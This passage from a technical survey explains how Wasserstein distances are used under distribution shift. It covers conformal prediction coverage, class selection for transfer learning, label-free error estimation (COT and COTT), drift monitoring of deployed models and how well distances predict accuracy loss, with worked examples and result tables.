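
The two parts add up exactly to the actual distance when errors on quiet roads rise, but partly cancel when errors on busy roads fall. They cancel because the target has more busy roads, while the forecasts for those roads have improved.

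Importance weighting removes the covariate part. It weights each calibration score by the ratio of its input's target density to its source density. Here the scores from quiet roads get a weight of 0.5 and those from busy roads 1.5, which turns $\nu_S$ into $\nu_M$. Computing the weights requires target inputs but no target labels.

That leaves only the concept part. In the first row of the table, weighting reduces the actual distance from 1.5 to 0.5. In the second row it increases the distance from 1.75 to 2.25, even though the upper bound falls. Xu and colleagues found such an increase on one of their six datasets, Seattle-loop, where weighting also made coverage worse.

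The concept part depends on target labels, which are usually unavailable. Xu and colleagues therefore assume that the target is an unknown mixture of several training groups, such as different road segments, for which they do have labels. For each group, they compare its scores with the calibration scores, reweighted to match that group's inputs. The concept part for any mixture is at most the weighted average of these group distances, because we can transport each group's scores separately. They add the distances to the training loss:

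$$\text{prediction loss} + \beta \sum_i W_1(\text{reweighted calibration scores},\ \text{scores of group } i).$$

The setting $\beta$ controls a trade-off between similar errors across groups and narrow ranges. A model can reduce the penalty by making larger errors in the easy groups, so that its errors are similar in all groups, but larger errors raise $\tau$ and widen the ranges.

They also bound the two parts in terms of the original data. The covariate part is at most $\kappa$ times the distance between source and target inputs, where $\kappa$ is the Lipschitz constant of the score under the source rule. The concept part is at most $\eta$ times the distance between the two rules' answers on target inputs, where $\eta$ is the largest ratio of a difference in scores to a difference in correct answers over all pairs of inputs. If two inputs have the same correct answer but the model's errors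 on them differ in size, $\eta$ is infinite. This will be true of most imperfect models, so the bound that uses $\eta$ will often be uninformative, although the split itself doesn't need $\eta$.

### Coverage in the experiments

Three of the six forecasting datasets contain traffic speeds from Seattle, San Francisco and San Bernardino, and two contain cases of influenza-like illness in American states and Japanese prefectures. The last contains 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, and Xu and colleagues added artificial shifts to this data. They used a small neural network for all six datasets and tested it on random mixtures of the training groups.

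Over coverage levels from 10% to 90%, Xu and colleagues' method had an average coverage gap of 3.2 percentage points. Its ranges were 37% narrower on average than those of a worst-case method, which makes its ranges wide enough for every possible mixture. The worst-case method guarantees its coverage, though, while the 3.2-point gap is only an average. When Xu and colleagues derived a guaranteed lower limit on coverage for their own method and held the worst-case method to the same limit, their ranges were only 26.9% narrower on average. In that comparison, their ranges were hardly narrower on Seattle-loop and were wider on the wing data.

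Ordinary conformal prediction always gave narrower ranges, but its coverage varied more around the desired level. The main benefit of weighting was narrower ranges. At the 80% level, weighting made them 28% narrower but slightly increased the average coverage gap, from 2.3 to 3.1 points.

The weights are hard to estimate when there are many input features. Xu and colleagues used kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump at each data point and adds up the bumps. They blame its errors for the poorer results on the wing data, which had the most features (five) and only 500 calibration examples.

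### Choosing source classes in a learned feature space

A network trained on a large, varied set of images tends to place pictures of similar objects close together in its learned feature space, even if its training data did not include their classes. Goyal and Edwards (2025) use this property in *Class-based Subset Selection for Transfer Learning under Extreme Label Shift* to decide which training classes will help with a new task.

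In their hardest setting, the source and target have no classes in common. For example, the target might have only a few labelled pictures of T-shirts, trousers and pullovers, while the source has seven other classes of clothing, shoes and bags. Training on all the source classes can hurt performance if some have little to do with the target.

The feature map is ResNet-50, an image network trained on the large ImageNet collection. Let $\nu_i$ be the feature distribution of source class $i$. Goyal and Edwards look for the class weights $w_i$, which are nonnegative and add up to 1, that solve

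$$\min_w\; W_1\Big(\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i,\ \nu_T\Big).$$

This is still a linear programme. The usual programme fixes how much probability leaves each source point. Here, $w_i/n_i$ leaves each of the $n_i$ examples in class $i$, and the solver chooses $w$ together with the transport plan.

Suppose three source classes lie at 0, 4 and 10 on a single feature, while half of the target lies at 1 and half at 4. With equal class weights the distance is about 2.83, mostly because a third of the source must be moved from 10. The best weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which drop the third class and reduce the distance to 0.5. Real classes are spread out, so increasing a class's weight gives more weight to its unhelpful examples as well as its helpful ones.

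After choosing the weights, Goyal and Edwards train a small network on the reweighted source classes. They then freeze every layer except the last, which they replace and train on the few labelled target examples. In the clothing example, the programme kept dresses, shirts and coats and dropped sandals, sneakers, bags and ankle boots.

They tested the method on four image collections with four choices of target classes each. The table shows the average accuracy for each collection.

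| Collection | Equal weight on all source classes | Weights from Wasserstein-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 55.5% | 60.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 77.9% | 80.8% |
| PACS (photographs, drawings and paintings) | 48.8% | 49.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 73.7% | 76.1% |

The method was more accurate than equal weights and four other ways of choosing classes in 13 of the 16 cases. Equal weights had the highest accuracy in two of the other three. Goyal and Edwards suggest that when the best weights are close to equal, sampling error in the weights can outweigh the benefit of choosing. Sampling error is a serious concern here because ResNet-50's final features have 2,048 coordinates.

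They also prove an upper bound on the target error. The bound is the sum of the source error, a multiple of the feature distance, a term for the difference between source and target labels, and a term for replacing the last layer. With no classes in common and labels represented as one-hot vectors, every source label is $\sqrt2$ away from every target label, and the theorem multiplies this distance by at least 1. The bound therefore always exceeds 1, the largest possible error rate, so it guarantees nothing about target accuracy. The label term is the same for every choice of weights, so it doesn't affect which classes the method selects.

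The experiments show that reducing the distance is a useful way to select training data, but they don't show how accuracy changes with distance, because Goyal and Edwards report no correlation between the two.

Ji and colleagues used the Wasserstein-2 distance in an earlier benchmark to quantify shifts in data that change over several periods. A model has to do well in the last period, and they assume that recent periods are usually closer to it than older ones. But methods that used the order of the periods did no better than methods that trained on all the past data together and then fine-tuned on the last period.

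### Estimating accuracy from predicted probabilities

A classifier usually outputs a probability for each class, and its confidence is the probability of the class it predicts. A simple way to estimate its error without labels is to subtract its average confidence from 1. If a model is 90% confident on average, we estimate an error of 10%. This estimate is correct if the model's probabilities match its true success rates, but models are often overconfident under distribution shift.

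Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, correct for this with a transport cost. They assume that each class is as common in the target as in the source, and assign the source's labels to the target examples in the way that minimizes the total cost. The cost of assigning label $y$ to an example is 1 minus the model's probability for $y$. The average cost is their estimate of the error, called Confidence Optimal Transport (COT).

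This is an order-1 Wasserstein distance between the predicted probability vectors and the labels, with labels again written as vectors with a single 1. The distance between two vectors is the largest difference in any coordinate. Lu and colleagues write the Wasserstein distance as $W_\infty$, where the $\infty$ refers to this distance between vectors, not to the order.

Suppose two classes, A and B, each make up half of the source. The model gives class A probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 on four target examples.

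- Average confidence lets every example have its preferred label, A. The estimated error is $(0.1+0.1+0.2+0.4)/4=0.2$.
- COT has to give label B to two examples. The cheapest choices are the two with the least confidence in A, so the estimate is $(0.1+0.1+0.8+0.6)/4=0.4$.

If half of the examples really belong to class B, the model gets at least those two wrong, so its true error is at least 0.5. COT's estimate is still too low but much closer to the true error.

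The COT estimate is never lower than the average confidence estimate, because it minimizes the same objective under an extra constraint. It is also at least half of what Lu and colleagues call the pseudo-label shift, the distance between the predicted and true class frequencies. In the example this shift is 0.5, so the COT estimate is at least 0.25. The second bound follows from the triangle inequality. The predicted labels are the closest labels to the probability vectors, so the total distance from the predicted labels to the vectors and then to the true labels is at most twice the COT estimate.

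COT measures the error itself, so it isn't zero when there is no shift. For a well-calibrated model with 80% accuracy on the source, it gives about 0.2 on new source data. According to *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport* (2023), an earlier paper on the method, a user needs only the class frequencies and doesn't have to store any source examples.

A variant called COTT counts the assignments whose transport cost exceeds a threshold instead of averaging all the costs, which reduces the effect of a few very high costs. It sets the threshold so that, on labelled source data, the share of assignments above it equals the true error rate. It then reports the share of target assignments above the same threshold as its estimate of the target error.

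Lu and colleagues tested both methods on eleven datasets. The table gives the average difference between estimated and true error, in percentage points, for some of these datasets. ATC is an earlier method that counts the examples whose confidence falls below a threshold. The ATC figures are for the version that measures confidence by the entropy of the probabilities.

| Dataset and shift | Average confidence | ATC | COT | COTT |
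|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, blur and other image corruptions | 9.1 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet, newly collected images or sketches | 8.5 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new kinds of object in each class | 31.4 | 16.6 | 17.8 | 10.5 |
| Camelyon17, tissue slides from other hospitals | 9.4 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| CivilComments, online comments | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

COT was more accurate than average confidence in all 17 comparisons, and COTT was more accurate than this version of ATC in 14. The improvement was largest where the models were most overconfident. On Nonliving-26, ATC sometimes estimated an error of about 10% when the true error was close to 100%.

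The methods assume that class frequencies are the same in source and target, and they can overestimate the error when this is false. If all four examples above belong to class A, the model makes no errors, but COT still estimates the error at 0.4. Lu and colleagues found such an overestimate on CivilComments, where the class frequencies differ. COTT did worst of the methods in the table on that dataset. Concept shift can cause an underestimate, because the error can rise while the model's outputs, and therefore these estimates, stay the same.

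### Monitoring deployed models

A monitoring system can use the Wasserstein-1 distance to track a model's inputs, embeddings or output scores. Every day or week, it compares a new sample with a reference sample from a period when the model worked well, and it raises an alarm if the distance is clearly larger than the within-group baseline.

The distance can be small even when scores change in ways that matter to users. Suppose a bank blocks every payment with a fraud score above 0.95, which is 1% of payments. If another 1% move from 0.94 to 0.96, the distance is only $0.01\times0.02=0.0002$, but the bank now blocks twice as many payments. If instead all scores below 0.90 rise by 0.01, the distance is nearly 50 times as large, but the number of blocked payments stays the same. Someone who acts on a threshold should therefore also monitor the share of scores above it.

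Retraining a model can cause the same problem. Other teams may have tuned their rules to the old scores, for instance by acting on new customers above 0.85 and long-standing premium customers above 0.95. A retrained model may rank cases better but produce different scores, so all of these rules need new thresholds. Dewani, Das and colleagues, in *Enhancing MLOps efficiency through Distributionally Invariant Models*, describe a method developed at Amazon that prevents this during training. They minimize

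$$\text{classification loss} + \lambda\, d(\text{new model's scores},\ \text{old model's scores}),$$

where $d$ is a Wasserstein distance or the KL divergence. Both models score the same recent data, so $d$ measures a change of model, whereas drift monitoring compares one model's scores on two datasets.

The method was tested on predicting unpaid loans and rain in Australia. The first four rows show each model's ROC-AUC, which measures how well it ranks cases. The last two show the change in the number of positive predictions relative to the old model, at the highest threshold tested.

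| | Rain | Unpaid loans |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 84.4% | 84.5% |
| Retrained, no penalty | 85.3% | 87.4% |
| Retrained, Wasserstein penalty | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Retrained, KL penalty | 84.8% | 84.6% |
| Change in positive predictions, Wasserstein | +0.3% | −9.2% |
| Change in positive predictions, KL | −0.4% | −41.2% |

The Wasserstein penalty kept the number of loan warnings much closer to the old level than the KL penalty did. Adjusting the retrained model's scores afterwards with a regression worked worst, removing almost all of the warnings at this threshold. But the Wasserstein penalty also reduced the ROC-AUC gain from retraining. The model with the penalty gained about half as much as the model without one on the loan data, and about three quarters as much on the rain data.

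Matching the old scores can also preserve their errors. If the old model overestimates the risk of default on recent loans, a new model with the same distribution of scores will overestimate it by the same amount on average. Dewani and colleagues ran a 12-week pilot on an internal lending model in two regions. By their company's own estimate, the method saves about 30% of the staff time needed for each update.

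An alarm on scores doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become worse. In these results, ordinary retraining noticeably changed the score distributions and improved the ranking of cases.

### Does the distance track the loss of accuracy?

To predict accuracy from the distance between two distributions, we need to know how much accuracy falls per unit of distance. We can estimate this rate from shifts where we have labels, but it may not be the same for other shifts. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) tested whether the rate stays the same across shifts, using image classifiers trained on ImageNet.

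They first applied artificial changes such as blur to labelled images and fitted a line that predicts the drop in accuracy from a distance between features. They used this line to predict accuracy on other kinds of artificial change and on natural shifts such as sketches, artistic renditions and video frames. The features came from the layer before the output.

Their measures included the maximum mean discrepancy and the Fréchet distance, which fits a normal distribution to each set of features and computes the Wasserstein-2 distance between the two fits. They compared these with a much simpler measure, the difference of confidences, which is the model's average confidence on the source minus its average confidence on the target. The table shows the average error of the predicted accuracy in percentage points.

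| Prediction method | Other artificial shifts | Natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that accuracy doesn't change | 33 | 23 |
| Average confidence | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| Fréchet distance | 3.9 | More than 9.2 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | Less than 7.6 | 10 |
| Difference of confidences | 3.9 | 5.0 |

The Fréchet distance was as good as the difference of confidences on artificial shifts, but worse than the average confidence on natural shifts. Guillory and colleagues suggest that these distances may mainly capture information about artificial shifts, or that a line fitted to artificial shifts may not carry over to natural ones. In terms of the error bound, the second explanation means that the risk changes at a different rate when the features move in a different direction.

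If the feature map is the model's confidence, the difference of confidences is a difference in means, so its absolute value is a lower bound on $W_1$. Its sign also shows whether the model has become more or less confident, which $W_1$ does not. This suggests that the choice of feature may matter more than the choice of distance. Confidence is related to whether the model is right, while many directions in an embedding have little to do with its errors.

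Accuracy predictions based on confidence can also be far off. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs selected because a classifier got them wrong, predictions from the difference of confidences were off by 39 points. Average confidence was off by 48, and most of the other methods did worse than that. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, a version of the difference of confidences that needs no fitted line was off by 31 points on new kinds of object in Nonliving-26, compared with 18 for COT.

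Xu and colleagues tested the Wasserstein-1 distance itself, but against coverage instead of accuracy. For each dataset, they computed the rank correlation, over many targets, between the distance and the average coverage gap. A correlation of 1 means that the distance puts the targets in the same order as their average coverage gaps.

| Dataset | Wasserstein-1 | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
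| Wing noise | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Traffic, San Francisco | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
| Traffic, San Bernardino | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Traffic, Seattle | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Illness, United States | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Illness, Japan | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.53 |

The Wasserstein-1 distance had the highest correlation on five of the six datasets. The simple difference between the mean scores came fairly close, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.85. Some of the Wasserstein-1 correlation is built in, because the distance and the average coverage gap both come from the area between the same two curves. Computing the scores also requires target labels, which could be used to measure the coverage directly.

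A shift can come with better performance. In Dewani and colleagues' loan data, the share of unpaid loans fell from 16.6% in the older period to 10.7% in the newer one, and they call this their high-drift case because of that change. The old model's ROC-AUC rose from 67.2% to 84.5%. A monitor that raised an alarm at any drift would have given a false alarm here.

These studies offer only limited evidence about language models. Lu and colleagues tested DistilBERT, a small language model, on Amazon reviews and online comments. The transport estimate was off by 2.4 and 1.2 points, and the difference of confidences by 2.4 and 1.0, so transport gave no advantage. These tests used output probabilities, so they provide little evidence about distances between a language model's embeddings. Guillory and colleagues studied only image classifiers and didn't test the Wasserstein-1 distance.

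For any model, it helps to fit the relation between distance and accuracy on shifts similar to the expected ones. When Guillory and colleagues fitted their line to natural shifts instead of artificial ones, the error on ImageNet-A using the difference of confidences fell from 39 to 29 points. The distances between features also improved but still did worse than average confidence.
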